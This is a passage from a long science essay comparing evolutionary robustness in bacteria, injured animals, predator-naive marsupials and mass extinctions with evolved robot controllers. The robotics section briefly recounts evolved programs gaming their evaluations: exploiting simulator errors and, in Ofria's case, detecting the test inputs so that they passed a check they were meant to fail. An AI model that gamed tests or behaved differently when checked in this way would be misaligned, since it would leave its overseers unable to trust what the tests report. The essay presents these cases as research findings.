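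A lag time matched this closely to one treatment length gives little protection against a longer treatment. Ampicillin kills growing cells, so a strain that starts growing shortly after a three-hour treatment would be vulnerable for much of an eight-hour one. Lag time can also evolve to be shorter. In mild disinfectant, most of Schmidt and colleagues' populations evolved to start growing about an hour earlier than their ancestor, which would probably make them more vulnerable to ampicillin.

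Van den Bergh, Michiels and colleagues (2016), in *Frequency of antibiotic application drives rapid evolutionary adaptation of Escherichia coli persistence*, varied how often they treated the bacteria with antibiotics. Bet-hedging theory predicts that more frequent killing favours a higher rate of switching into dormancy. Persistence adapted quickly to the frequency of treatment, and the researchers could explain the switching rates they observed with this theory. Under conditions close to once-daily dosing, changing a single letter of DNA was enough for 20 to 100% of the cells to survive.

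Sulaiman and Lam (2021) review these experiments in *Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment*. They report that over one round of treatment, Van den Bergh and colleagues' tolerant strains left 160 to 360 times as many descendants as the ancestor, mainly because they formed persisters about 1,000 times as fast. Without the antibiotic, the tolerant strains grew less well than the ancestor.

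Daily treatment exposes every population to the danger in every cycle, so these experiments measure how fast selection works against a frequent danger. They can't show whether selection would maintain the same protection against a danger that occurs once in thousands of generations.

### Populations that died out

Repeated killing often wiped out the bacteria instead of making them more tolerant. In *Heterogeneous survival upon disinfection underlies evolution of increased tolerance*, Nordholt, Sobisch and colleagues (2024) exposed *E. coli* to other disinfectants, again in cycles of killing and regrowth. All twelve populations treated with glutaraldehyde died out within eleven cycles, as did all six treated with chlorhexidine, though some of them survived better for a few cycles first. Populations treated with isopropanol adapted, as those treated with benzalkonium chloride had in the earlier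 experiment.

The killing curves differed in the same way. Glutaraldehyde and chlorhexidine killed the cells as a single group, with no sign of persisters. The researchers estimated that about eight cells in 10,000 were persisters for isopropanol, and about 30 in 10,000 for benzalkonium chloride.

Persisters make survival less sensitive to small variations in the treatment. If all cells died at the same rate and one in 10,000 survived the planned exposure, only one in 100 million would survive an exposure twice as long. The researchers passed on a sample that had held about 100 million cells before treatment, so about one would still be alive. A slightly harsher treatment than usual could therefore end the population. With persisters, the survival curve levels off, and the extra time kills far fewer of the remaining cells. The population then has more rounds of regrowth in which a useful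 mutation can appear.

A treatment that kills every cell can't improve the population. A cell that survives nine minutes of a ten-minute treatment leaves no descendants, just like one that dies in the first minute. Selection by death can't use the difference between them, even if it might have been the start of an adaptation. An engineer who trains robots in a simulator can score them by how long they stay upright, and so can select among them even if they all fall. Gradient training can use the same score.

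The evidence linking persisters to adaptation comes from only four disinfectants. Nordholt and colleagues note that glutaraldehyde and chlorhexidine might also leave persisters at other concentrations. Even at the concentration they used, some cells survived chlorhexidine for more than 20 minutes, and the model without persisters fitted only slightly better than the model with them.

Windels, Cool and colleagues tested the link more directly, though in a simulation, in *Antibiotic dose and nutrient availability differentially drive the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2024). They treated *E. coli* with the antibiotic amikacin for five hours a day, with 24 populations in each condition. More populations died out when the dose was higher or when the cells had more nutrients during treatment. In matching simulations, they prevented persistence from evolving while still allowing resistance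 to evolve. Under the harsher conditions, the number of surviving populations fell from 207 to 3.

Most single resistance mutations raise the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) only slightly. A mutant that can grow at twice the ancestor's MIC still dies if the dose is 20 times that MIC. Persisters survive a much wider range of doses, so a population that forms more of them can last long enough to accumulate several resistance mutations.

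Persistence can also slow the evolution of resistance. *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* (Boccarella, Ruelens and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated populations in which 80% of cells were persisters with others in which only one in 20,000 was. It also reanalyses an experiment in which *E. coli* formed more persisters when nutrients were scarce. In both the simulations and the experiment, populations with many persisters mostly survived but evolved little resistance. Populations with few persisters often died out under severe treatment, and those that survived it in the experiment had all become highly resistant. When few non-resistant cells survive, a resistant mutant has little competition as the population regrows. Boccarella and colleagues acknowledge that nutrient levels may also have affected the experimental results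 in other ways.

Anyone who examined only the survivors of the severe treatment would conclude that harsh killing reliably produces strong protection. The same bias affects arguments from living animals, whose ancestors all survived.

### Other drugs and other doses

Tolerance to one poison sometimes protected bacteria against others and sometimes made them more vulnerable. Nordholt and colleagues tested their disinfectant-tolerant strains with four antibiotics to which the bacteria had never been exposed. Several strains survived a high dose of ampicillin 5 to 50 times as well as the ancestor. Four of the six strains survived a high dose of ciprofloxacin only about one-seventh as well as the ancestor, even though they did better than it at low doses. One strain also became more vulnerable to colistin, which is positively charged like the disinfectant.

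The evolved strains' growth disadvantage also shrank at antibiotic doses low enough for the ancestor to keep growing, and in ciprofloxacin several of them outgrew the ancestor. A disadvantage measured in one environment may therefore disappear in another, just as the protection may.

Sulaiman and Lam describe a more specialized case. Bacteria that evolved under repeated ampicillin treatment survived by growing into long filaments whenever they were exposed to the drug. Other antibiotics did not trigger this response and killed the population.

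*Extreme Antibiotic Persistence via Heterogeneity-Generating Mutations Targeting Translation* cites work in which changes in persistence affected survival of only one or a few drugs. Microbiologists had earlier thought that persisters could survive most antibiotics, and Van den Bergh and colleagues describe the tolerance in their own experiments as multidrug tolerance. The breadth of the protection probably depends on how the cells survive. Deep dormancy can protect cells from many drugs that attack growing cells, while a change in surface charge or shape protects against fewer.

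Whether repeated doses of a lethal drug increase persistence also depends on the bacteria's surroundings. *The Effect of the Gallbladder Environment during Chronic Infection* describes films of *Salmonella* Typhimurium that went through five rounds of ciprofloxacin. In rich medium, the share of persisters rose from about 6% to 58%. When the researchers also supplied fresh bile, as in a gallbladder, the share fell from about 9% to 4%.

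Persistence against benzalkonium chloride also occurred only in a narrow range of doses. In the unevolved strain, Nordholt and colleagues found persisters at concentrations between 50 and 70 micromolar. At 80 micromolar, a third more than the dose in their standard killing test, they detected no survivors after ten minutes.

### Fifty thousand generations without antibiotics

Bacteria can also become less tolerant once the killing stops. According to Sulaiman and Lam, the tolerant strains from Van den Bergh and colleagues' work eventually returned to about the ancestor's level of tolerance when they grew every day without the drug. The strains kept their original tolerance mutations, but new mutations that improved growth reversed the effect. But Van den Bergh and colleagues describe the return to low persistence as relatively slow and only partial.

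The longest test of this kind comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution without antibiotics. Each day, the experimenters move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for six or seven generations until the sugar runs out. If persistence is insurance against unpredictable dangers, a population that no longer faces them should gradually lose its persistence.

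Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, measured persistence against ampicillin and ciprofloxacin in bacteria from all twelve of the experiment's populations. After 50,000 generations, persistence in eleven of the populations had not changed significantly from the ancestor's. The twelfth had split into two coexisting types, and in one of them persistence had fallen against ciprofloxacin but not ampicillin. The researchers tested only one strain of each type from that generation, so they could have missed smaller changes.

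Some biologists consider persisters an unavoidable result of errors inside cells, not an adaptation. The one clear decline in persistence counts against that view, because it shows that *E. coli* can evolve to produce fewer persisters. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues suggest that the daily period of starvation may have helped to maintain persistence elsewhere. The type whose persistence declined grows on acetate, a waste product, while its neighbours starve, so it may gain less from lying dormant.

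Persistence may also have lasted because it slows growth so little. In nature, the share of persisters ranges from about one cell in 100 million to one in 100. If one cell in 100,000 misses each day's growth, a mutant that forms no persisters gains only 0.001% a day on the rest of the population. Over the roughly 7,500 days that 50,000 generations take, that adds up to about 8%, far too little for a new mutant to take over. If one cell in 100 missed each day's growth, the same mutant would gain 1% a day and could take over within several years. A protective trait that slows growth very little can therefore remain for tens of thousands of generations after the danger is gone.

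Other defences did weaken. Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested the same twelve populations against 15 antibiotics and found that they tended to become more susceptible to most of them. Some mutations that speed up growth may also weaken a cell's defences. Other harmful mutations may have accumulated because no antibiotic was present to kill the cells that carried them. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026), in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, found that random differences between individual strains from Lenski's experiment also significantly affected their susceptibility.

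## Animals after injury, new predators and mass extinctions

An animal that loses a leg has to control a body it has never had before, and so does a damaged walking robot. Leg loss therefore allows a closer comparison with machines than a poison such as disinfectant, which bacteria survive through their chemistry or by lying dormant.

### Walking and flying with missing parts

Kane, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised learning reveals rapid gait adaptation after leg loss and regrowth*, filmed young tarantulas raised in captivity that had never lost a leg. A tarantula normally runs with its eight legs in two sets of four, which take turns on the ground. The researchers chilled each spider until it stopped responding, glued the tips of one front leg and one hind leg to a card, and let it wake up. They chose two legs from the same set because losing these should disrupt the normal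 gait most. The spider soon shed both legs, as tarantulas do when something traps a leg.

The spiders switched to new gaits in their first runs after losing two legs. Sometimes the complete set of four legs alternated with the two legs left from the other set, so only two legs were on the ground for part of each stride. At other times the spiders used their six remaining legs as two sets of three. They also spread their legs wider, which made them more stable. Within a day they ran as fast as before, and their paths were no more winding.

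Kane and colleagues looked at how quickly the spiders changed gait to find out whether they had learned their new gaits. An animal that learns by correcting its mistakes should improve gradually, while one whose control system can already cope should settle into a stable gait at once. The spiders changed gait at once. After the spiders' legs had grown back, the researchers made five of the animals shed two legs again and found no sign that experience helped, though five animals are too few to rule out a small benefit.

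Other species recover almost as quickly. Kane and colleagues cite experiments in which *Microvelia*, a small aquatic insect, returned to its earlier speed one day after losing a leg, a harvestman after two days and a cockroach after three. The harvestmen, studied in *Rapid recovery of locomotor performance after leg loss in harvestmen* (Escalante, Badger and Elias, 2020), never regrow their legs. The cockroaches and *Microvelia* returned to their old gaits after a period of irregular stepping, while harvestmen, scorpions and crabs adopt new ones. Recovery is not always complete, as spiders with missing legs ran significantly slower than intact ones in some earlier studies, though not all.

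Stick insects walk more cautiously after losing a leg. An intact stick insect sometimes swings three legs at a time and sometimes keeps at least four on the ground. In the experiments described in *Effects of functional decoupling of a leg*, insects that had lost any one leg almost never swung three at a time. If they coordinated their steps at all, they kept more feet on the ground.

Many flying insects also cope with a lot of damage. Most can still fly without their hindwings, according to *Effect of Hindwings on the Aerodynamics and Passive Dynamic Stability*, but a moth and a butterfly accelerated and turned more slowly after researchers cut theirs off. That could get them killed, since moth species with longer hindwings are better at escaping bats.

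An easy test can make an injured animal look more robust than it is. In *Isolation of Aggressive Behavior Mutants in Drosophila*, researchers shot fruit flies into a cylinder with sticky walls and recorded how high they landed. Among flies with cut wings, only those with no wings left landed significantly lower than intact flies. The researchers concluded that the test was probably too coarse to detect the milder damage flies suffer in nature.

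### How the remaining parts take over

Nerve cells near an insect's legs control much of its walking. *Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles*, a study of crickets, describes networks that help to coordinate the legs from the thoracic ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells in the middle part of the body. The brain doesn't have to plan every step, so the other legs can keep stepping when one is gone.

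Feedback about load then changes the timing. In an insect's fastest gait, the right front and right hind legs swing forward together while the right middle leg holds up that side. If the insect lost its right middle leg but kept this timing, its right side would drop at every other step. But sensors in an insect's legs respond to strain in the hard outer skin, and a leg that carries weight tends to stay down until another leg takes over the load. With the middle leg gone, whichever remaining right leg touches down first carries the weight of that side and stays down while the other swings. The front and hind legs then step in turn, and no circuit has to detect that a leg is missing.

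*Effects of functional decoupling of a leg* presents a computer model of the three legs on one side of a stick insect. When the modellers disconnected one leg from the other two, the remaining coordinated stepping matched the more cautious pattern seen in real insects, which supports the idea that the connections between legs matter. The model has no legs on the other side, so it can't distinguish between the two cautious gaits that the insects use.

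Some compensation for injury needs no nerves. A fly's halteres, two small club-shaped organs behind its wings, sense the body's rotation and have to beat in time with the wings. A damaged wing meets less air resistance, so the wings beat faster. *Wings and halteres act as coupled dual oscillators in flies* reports that mechanical linkages in the fly's thorax make the halteres speed up with the wings, which keeps them in time.

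Animals also have spare capacity and parts that can do more than one job. A water strider usually rows with both middle legs together. When it carries prey, it sometimes supports its body with one middle leg and rows with the other. According to *Locomotory Behavior of Water Striders with Amputated Legs*, the middle legs carry more weight after an amputation, and either stay on the water throughout the stroke or lift off only briefly. An insect that already uses its legs in different ways has less to change when it loses one.

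This spare capacity doesn't cover every injury. A fly that loses the ends of its wings can often still fly, but one that loses its halteres can't fly freely. It can still change its behavior, though. In *A decision underlies phototaxis in an insect*, flies with damaged wings were less attracted to light than intact flies, and losing only the wingtips had a smaller effect. Flies without halteres preferred the dark in one of the tests. Perhaps a fly that can't take off is safer where it is harder to see.

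Learning probably plays a small part in these recoveries. The cockroaches could have learned during their three days, but Kane and colleagues consider the earlier results on insects and harvestmen more consistent with a control system that can already cope with injury. Selection can produce such a system, but an engineer can also build local reflexes, load sensors, linkages and spare legs into a robot, then use gradient training for the rest of its control.

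### Injuries that are common

Losing a leg is a serious but common injury for spiders. In field studies that Kane and colleagues cite, between 5 and 40% of spiders were missing at least one leg. Harvestmen also lose legs often. Insect wings don't heal, and *The probability of wing damage in the dragonfly Sympetrum vulgatum* reports evidence that they have several features that help prevent damage.

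Selection can easily act on a danger this common. If 5% of spiders lose a leg and a trait prevents a 10% drop in the number of offspring those spiders have, the trait's advantage is 0.5%, which is 100 times the drift threshold for an effective population size of 10,000. The share of spiders that lose legs is probably higher than in the field counts, because the counts leave out spiders that died soon after the injury.

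Spiders' ability to walk after losing a leg may have evolved through selection for walking on rough ground rather than through leg loss itself. A foot often slips or finds nothing to stand on, and the load feedback that helps a spider adjust also helps it walk with a missing leg. Selection could therefore have prepared spiders for leg loss before any of them lost a leg. This robustness would be useful because it would extend from a common problem to a rarer one, but engineers can get the same benefit by training a robot on rough ground.

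The tarantulas in the experiment had never lost a leg, but their ancestors had. A danger new to the whole lineage is a much harder test of robustness.

### Quolls that stopped fearing dingoes

In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, cat-sized Australian marsupials that hunt small animals, to an island without cats or dingoes. About 13 generations later, Jolly, Webb and Phillips tested quolls from the island and from the mainland (*The perils of paradise*, 2018). To reach food, a quoll had to push its snout through a hole in a box, and some of the holes had dingo or cat fur around them. Mainland quolls recognized and avoided the scent of both predators. So did their young, which had grown up in captivity and had never met a predator. The island quolls showed no aversion to either scent.

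The captive-born young make it possible to distinguish inborn fear from learned fear. Jolly and Phillips report in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens* that young quolls from the island, also raised in captivity, did not respond to dingo scent. They conclude that the fear had disappeared through evolution. Chance may have contributed if the quolls that founded the island population happened to be unusually bold.

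If selection alone caused the quolls' loss of caution, it must have been strong. If one inherited difference separates cautious quolls from bold ones, cautious quolls would have to leave about 36% fewer offspring than bold ones in every generation for their share to fall from 95% to 5% in 13 generations. Jolly and Phillips suggest why caution could be such a disadvantage. Without predators, the population grew beyond what the island could support within four years. A quoll that stopped feeding to watch for dingoes then lost food to one that kept eating.

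On the island, a cautious quoll got less food every day. Dormancy in the long-running *E. coli* experiment slowed growth very little, and most of the populations kept it through 50,000 generations without antibiotics.

Some animals keep their defences much longer than the quolls did. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* reports that California ground squirrels can still recognize rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years apart from them. The zoologist Kiyoko Gotanda found that small ground finches in the Galápagos continued to flee readily for several generations after people had removed introduced predators, even though fleeing took time from feeding and breeding, according to the University of Cambridge.

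One explanation is that the remaining predators keep a general wariness useful. Kangaroo and wallaby species that lost all their predators quickly lost their defences too, while losing only one or two predators had little effect. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* reports similar evidence from woylies, small relatives of kangaroos. In a fenced reserve without predatory mammals, woylies differed clearly from those outside after 11 years. In another reserve, where a native predator remained, they hardly differed after seven years. Two reserves are too few to separate the predator's effect from other differences between the sites.

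Gaining a new defence can take far longer than losing one. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* compares bandicoots on the Australian mainland, where dingoes arrived about 4,000 years ago, with those in Tasmania, which never had dingoes. Mainland bandicoots avoid domestic dogs, but Tasmanian bandicoots still don't after about 200 years alongside dogs and cats.

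### Bilbies and bettongs that lived with cats

Cats and foxes, which European settlers brought to Australia, have devastated many native mammals. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, proposed exposing threatened animals to small numbers of these predators so that the prey could both learn and evolve. The researchers tried this at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia.

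An earlier release there had failed because the predator was too effective. In 2008, 66 burrowing bettongs, rabbit-sized relatives of kangaroos, were released into a 26-square-kilometre paddock. They survived for more than three years, until a single fox got through a hole in the fence. *Understanding predator densities for successful co-existence of alien predators and threatened prey* (Moseby, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the bettongs were extinct within 12 months. In late 2014 the researchers released 353 more bettongs into the paddock, along with 47 greater bilbies, which are burrowing marsupials with long ears. This time the predators were cats, whose density rose from one in the whole paddock to about one per two square kilometres. Both marsupial species bred and increased over the next three years.

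In *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (2019), Ross, Letnic and colleagues tested whether living with cats for two years had made the bilbies safer from them. They attached radio transmitters to 21 bilbies from the cat paddock and 21 from a paddock without predators, then released them all into a third area with more cats. In the first week, 14% of the cat-exposed bilbies died, compared with 43% of the others. Over 40 days, 33% of the cat-exposed bilbies and 71% of the others died, counting only animals whose fate the researchers knew. Cats had killed every bilby found dead.

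The difference was only just statistically significant, and 12 transmitters fell off before the 40 days ended. The cat-exposed bilbies had also been warier in a test pen before the release. They moved less and spent more time under cover during the first five minutes, though the difference had disappeared after ten.

The bilbies may have learned to avoid cats, or the cats may have eaten the less wary ones. Ross and colleagues could not tell which, and they suggest testing the same individuals before and after they live with predators. Selection would explain the difference if the survivors had been just as wary at the start, and learning would explain it if they had become warier.

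The evidence for selection is better for the bettongs. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues, in *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, followed them for five years and compared them with bettongs in a predator-free paddock. The cat-exposed bettongs came to flee from an approaching person at about twice the distance, and their hind feet grew longer relative to the other group's. Before the cats became very numerous, survival among the exposed bettongs also rose with foot length, by about 16% of the average for each standard deviation. Foot length made no difference to survival in the predator-free paddock.

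The researchers then moved adults from both groups into one pen and measured their young. The hind feet of the eight offspring of cat-exposed parents were about 2.6 millimetres longer than those of the 13 offspring of parents from the other group. Their feet are about ten centimetres long. This suggests the bettongs inherited the difference, although a mother's experience can sometimes affect her young without genetic change. Moseby and colleagues did not test the offspring's flight distance, and they think learning may explain why flight distance kept increasing.

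The longer feet and earlier flight did not protect the population once there were more cats. By late 2017 there were about two cats per square kilometre, and a population of over 1,000 bettongs fell sharply. The researchers found no selection for longer feet during this decline. Few survivors were left to measure, and the cats may have killed bettongs regardless of their differences. Very heavy killing can leave too few survivors for selection to act on, as with the bacteria that disinfectants wiped out. When bettongs from the cat paddock later went to new areas with cats, they survived no better than those from the predator-free paddock.

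A year later, the bettongs without predators had become so numerous that food ran short in a drought, and 18 of 22 radio-collared animals died in under five months. In the cat paddock, where far fewer bettongs were competing for food, only three collared animals died over the same period.

Bettongs store fat in their tails. Before the crashes, animals with thinner tails survived better in both paddocks. This puzzled the researchers, who suspect that tail width may reflect age. During the drought, animals with thicker tails survived better. A population shaped mainly by selection in ordinary years could therefore have been less prepared for the drought.

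### Which genera survived mass extinctions

A similar reversal might occur on a much larger scale during mass extinctions. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) counts five major ones in the past 550 million years, or roughly one every 110 million years. That is far too rare for selection to maintain a defence that has drawbacks in normal times, such as the goats' thick coats. A population would need to have the right trait for another reason, or adapt during the catastrophe.

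In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski argued that survival follows different rules in mass extinctions than in ordinary times. In ordinary times, a genus (a group of closely related species) is less likely to die out if it has many species or if each of them lives across a wide area. Jablonski found that neither advantage protected clams and snails in the end-Cretaceous extinction, which followed an asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Genera whose species together covered a wide area still survived better, but later studies found that this advantage is weaker in mass extinctions than in ordinary times.

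*Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) looked for this weakening in 6,562 genera of fossil sea-floor animals from five classes: snails, clams, trilobites and two classes of brachiopods, which are shelled animals that resemble clams. The study used a method that biologists developed to estimate survival in marked animals, which allows for the chance that a genus was alive in a period but left no known fossils. In ordinary times, a wide range strongly protected genera in all five classes. In mass extinctions, the protection was weaker for clams and snails, and the study detected none for trilobites or brachiopods.

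Body size had a weaker and less consistent effect. Snail genera with smaller bodies were more likely to die out both in ordinary times and in mass extinctions. Larger trilobites were more likely to die out in mass extinctions but slightly less likely to in ordinary times. Among clams, size affected extinction risk in ordinary times but had no measurable effect in mass extinctions.

These comparisons cover only five mass extinctions but 81 ordinary intervals, so the estimates for mass extinctions are much less certain. For both brachiopod classes, a model with the same rules at all times fitted best. But *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (Foster et al., 2023) also found that range and the number of species in a genus were usually the main predictors of survival, except during mass extinctions.

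The effect of range may be weaker because a single disaster can hit many regions at once. Suppose a genus lives in ten regions, and a disaster has an even chance of wiping it out in each. If the regions' fates are independent, the genus dies out about once in 1,000 such disasters. If all ten regions share the same fate, it dies out half the time, as often as a genus that lives in only one region. A wide range therefore protects against local disasters, just as a bird's second nest protects against a flood that hits only one nest.

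Geographic range is also a property of a whole genus, and having relatives on another coast doesn't make an individual snail hardier. The fossil comparisons measure which genera lasted, so they may reveal little about how well individual animals coped.

Animals' own traits can matter more in a mass extinction. Payne and colleagues report that sea animals with heavy shells and simple breathing and circulatory systems suffered most in the end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago. Rapid warming probably left them short of oxygen, while more acidic water made shells harder to maintain. In the end-Cretaceous extinction, by contrast, animals that should have been more sensitive to acidic water survived better, so a trait that helped in one extinction did not necessarily help in the other.

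This also has exceptions. *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions* examines how foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells, fared in five ancient extinctions. Larger ones were at significantly greater risk in three of the extinctions and tended to be at greater risk in the other two. Small size may therefore have given foraminifera fairly general protection, although selection need not have favoured small size for that reason.

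Mass extinctions account for only a small share of extinctions in the fossil record (Jablonski 2017, *Approaches to Macroevolution*), but their effects can be permanent. Most of the selection that shaped the survivors happened in ordinary times, when the traits that mattered were often different from those that mattered during mass extinctions.

### A sample of survivors

Judging evolution's reliability only from living species is survivorship bias, because it leaves out the species that went extinct. Looking only at the bacteria that survived severe antibiotic treatment is the same error.

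Suppose 1,000 lineages go through ten catastrophes, and each lineage has an even chance of surviving each one, whatever its traits. About one lineage will survive all ten, but its chance of surviving the next will still be one in two. An engineer could give the same false impression of robustness by training 1,000 robots and showing visitors only the one that had never fallen.

The burrowing bettong disappeared from the whole Australian mainland after cats and foxes arrived, but it survived on a few islands that the predators never reached. Its close relative, the desert bettong, had no island populations and is extinct. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* describes several other pairs of related species with the same pattern. The burrowing bettong's survival is therefore weak evidence about its defences, and a single fox destroyed the population released into the Arid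 Recovery paddock in 2008.

Conservation records help correct the bias because they include failures. Ross and colleagues cite a count of 380 attempts to move Australian animals to new or former homes between 1880 and 2009, of which 123 succeeded. Introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals. Fossils also help because they preserve many of the genera that died out, but they rarely show how an individual animal died.

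Kane and colleagues filmed the same tarantulas before and after they lost legs, so the recovery was real and not a product of survivorship bias. The bias does affect the further claim that selection reliably produces such abilities, because lineages that failed to evolve them may have gone extinct before anyone could study them.

Some of the difference between survivors and the rest may also be real. If some lineages are more fragile than others and their descendants inherit that fragility, catastrophes will remove them more often and leave a sturdier group. This is selection by death among whole lineages. It can work only if the same weakness matters in successive catastrophes, and with only five mass extinctions to study, palaeontologists have few chances to check. A fair comparison with trained networks would have to include the lineages that died out, or else include only the networks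 that had passed every test so far.

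## Robots whose controllers were evolved

An engineer who evolves robot controllers can record every lineage that fails, whereas many failed animal lineages left no fossils. The engineer also decides which dangers the robots meet and how often.

### One experiment from start to finish

Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved a controller for a simulated cart with two poles hinged on top. The controller has to keep both poles from falling by moving the cart back and forth along a short track. It is a small neural network that takes in the cart's position, the angles of the poles, and the slope and friction of the ground, and outputs a force that pushes the cart.

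The network has 171 adjustable numbers. Its artificial genome stores each as eight bits, so a genome is a string of 1,368 ones and zeros. The experiment begins with 100 random genomes.

Each controller then goes through a series of trials that start with different slopes, friction, speeds and pole angles. A trial ends after 1,000 time steps, or earlier if a pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart runs off the track. The controller's score is the share of the 1,000 steps it completed, averaged over its trials.

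The program makes one offspring per parent by copying the parent's genome and flipping each bit with a probability of about 1%, which changes about 14 bits per offspring. It then ranks the 200 parents and offspring by score, deletes the worse half, and repeats the process for thousands of generations.

This is selection by removal, but controllers are ranked by their average scores, so one that occasionally drops a pole can easily stay in the population. When a pole falls, the controller loses only the rest of that trial, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

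In most practical projects, the last step is to load the best controller onto a real machine. Milano and colleagues' cart exists only in a simulator. Most such evolution takes place in simulators because, as *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) explains, evolution on hardware allows far fewer trials, wears out the robot, and can break it when a bad gait comes up.

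### When the simulator is wrong

Controllers that do well in a simulator often fail on the real robot, a problem called the reality gap. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Over ten runs, the best evolved gaits moved the simulated robot an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds. The same gaits moved the real robot only 411 millimetres, and the distance varied widely between runs.

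Only two numbers defined each gait, so the researchers could map the whole range of gaits with 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulator had four regions of fast gaits, while the real robot seemed to have only one important one. The two maps matched in a small zone. Much of the error came from slipping feet, which the simulator modelled badly, and from unstable gaits, in which small inaccuracies grow quickly.

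Selection favours any controller that raises its score by exploiting an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gained speed by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated fast motion inaccurately and the accumulated errors gave them free energy. In another project, a program for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck evolved to apply a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

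Evolution on real hardware can fail in a similar way. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, which was the only temperature at which circuits had been tested during selection. It also relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

In one story in the collection, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs had spread. After he varied the inputs, the programs that spread used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck. Deletion had selected for passing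 the test, which was easier than copying no faster than the parent.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are. In one case that favours evolution, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of them did so by spinning in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often than the textbook solution. The robots evolved as physical machines, so those differences were present during evolution.

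Gradient training does not avoid the reality gap either. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), learned gaits that did well in simulation did poorly on a real four-legged robot until the researchers improved the simulator and added random disturbances.

The remedies mostly work by letting real failures affect the score. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) lists several, such as adding noise to the simulation or finishing the evolution on hardware. Mouret and colleagues tested one gait on the real robot every 20 generations and used the results to predict where the simulator was unreliable. Selection then favoured gaits that were both fast and predictable. With only about ten real tests per run, this method produced better gaits on the real robot than any other they compared. These gaits were slower than the fastest possible, in simulation or in reality.

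### How much the surroundings should vary

A controller that evolves under one set of conditions may fail under others even when the simulator is accurate. Milano and colleagues therefore varied the number of trials each controller went through and how often the program drew new conditions for those trials. They tested the best controllers in 1,000 new trials. The scores below are out of 1,000 and come from the best settings for each schedule.

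| New conditions | Best number of trials per controller | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 659 |
| Every generation | 25 | 710 |
| Every 100 generations | 25 | 760 |

Controllers evolved on a single unchanging trial scored no more than 95. Adding trials helped a great deal but did not fully make up for unchanging conditions. In a further set of runs, changing the conditions every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations worked about equally well, and all five rates did better than faster or slower ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, give the moderate rate as 20 to 50 generations, which falls within this range.

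This is probably because selection needs time under each set of conditions. If conditions never change, selection keeps favouring controllers that suit those trials. If they change every generation, a controller may rank highly because it happens to suit 25 trials that will not come up again, and a useful mutation can disappear before it spreads. A period of 100 generations gives good mutations time to spread, and controllers that suited only the old trials then score poorly when the conditions change.

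Milano and colleagues found some support for this. Lineages changed most, in both genes and behaviour, when conditions changed every 100 generations. Lineages that changed more also tended to perform better, with a correlation of about 0.5, though this doesn't prove that the extra change caused the improvement. They found no sign that a few unusually favourable environments were responsible, since copies of the same populations, evolved under 100 different sets of conditions, improved by similar amounts at first.

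A simpler possible explanation is that when conditions change every generation, the program has to retest the parents as well as test their offspring, so the same number of trials may allow fewer generations. But the 100-generation schedule also did best when every run lasted 5,000 generations.

Pagliuca and Nolfi found that the best rate at which to change conditions depends on the algorithm. They used a harder version of the task, in which the second pole was half as long as the first instead of a tenth, and scored controllers from 0 to 1. A simple method that keeps the best individuals, similar to the one Milano and colleagues used, scored 0.04 when conditions never changed, 0.15 when they changed every generation and 0.34 when they changed every ten. But for two of the five methods, xNES and sNES, changing conditions every generation gave the highest score.

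Those two methods and a third, CMA-ES, keep a probability distribution over the network's weights rather than a list of separate individuals. They draw sample networks from the distribution and shift it towards the samples that scored well. This amounts to estimating a gradient, and the estimate builds up over many generations, so it averages over changing conditions. On the pole task, all three outperformed the simple method and NEAT, which also evolves the network's wiring. CMA-ES and xNES also did so in simulated car racing and in a task where ten robots gathered food. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that the advantage may come from the gradient estimate, from a preference for networks that tolerate changes to their weights, or from both. In these experiments, the selection methods closest to gradient training worked best.

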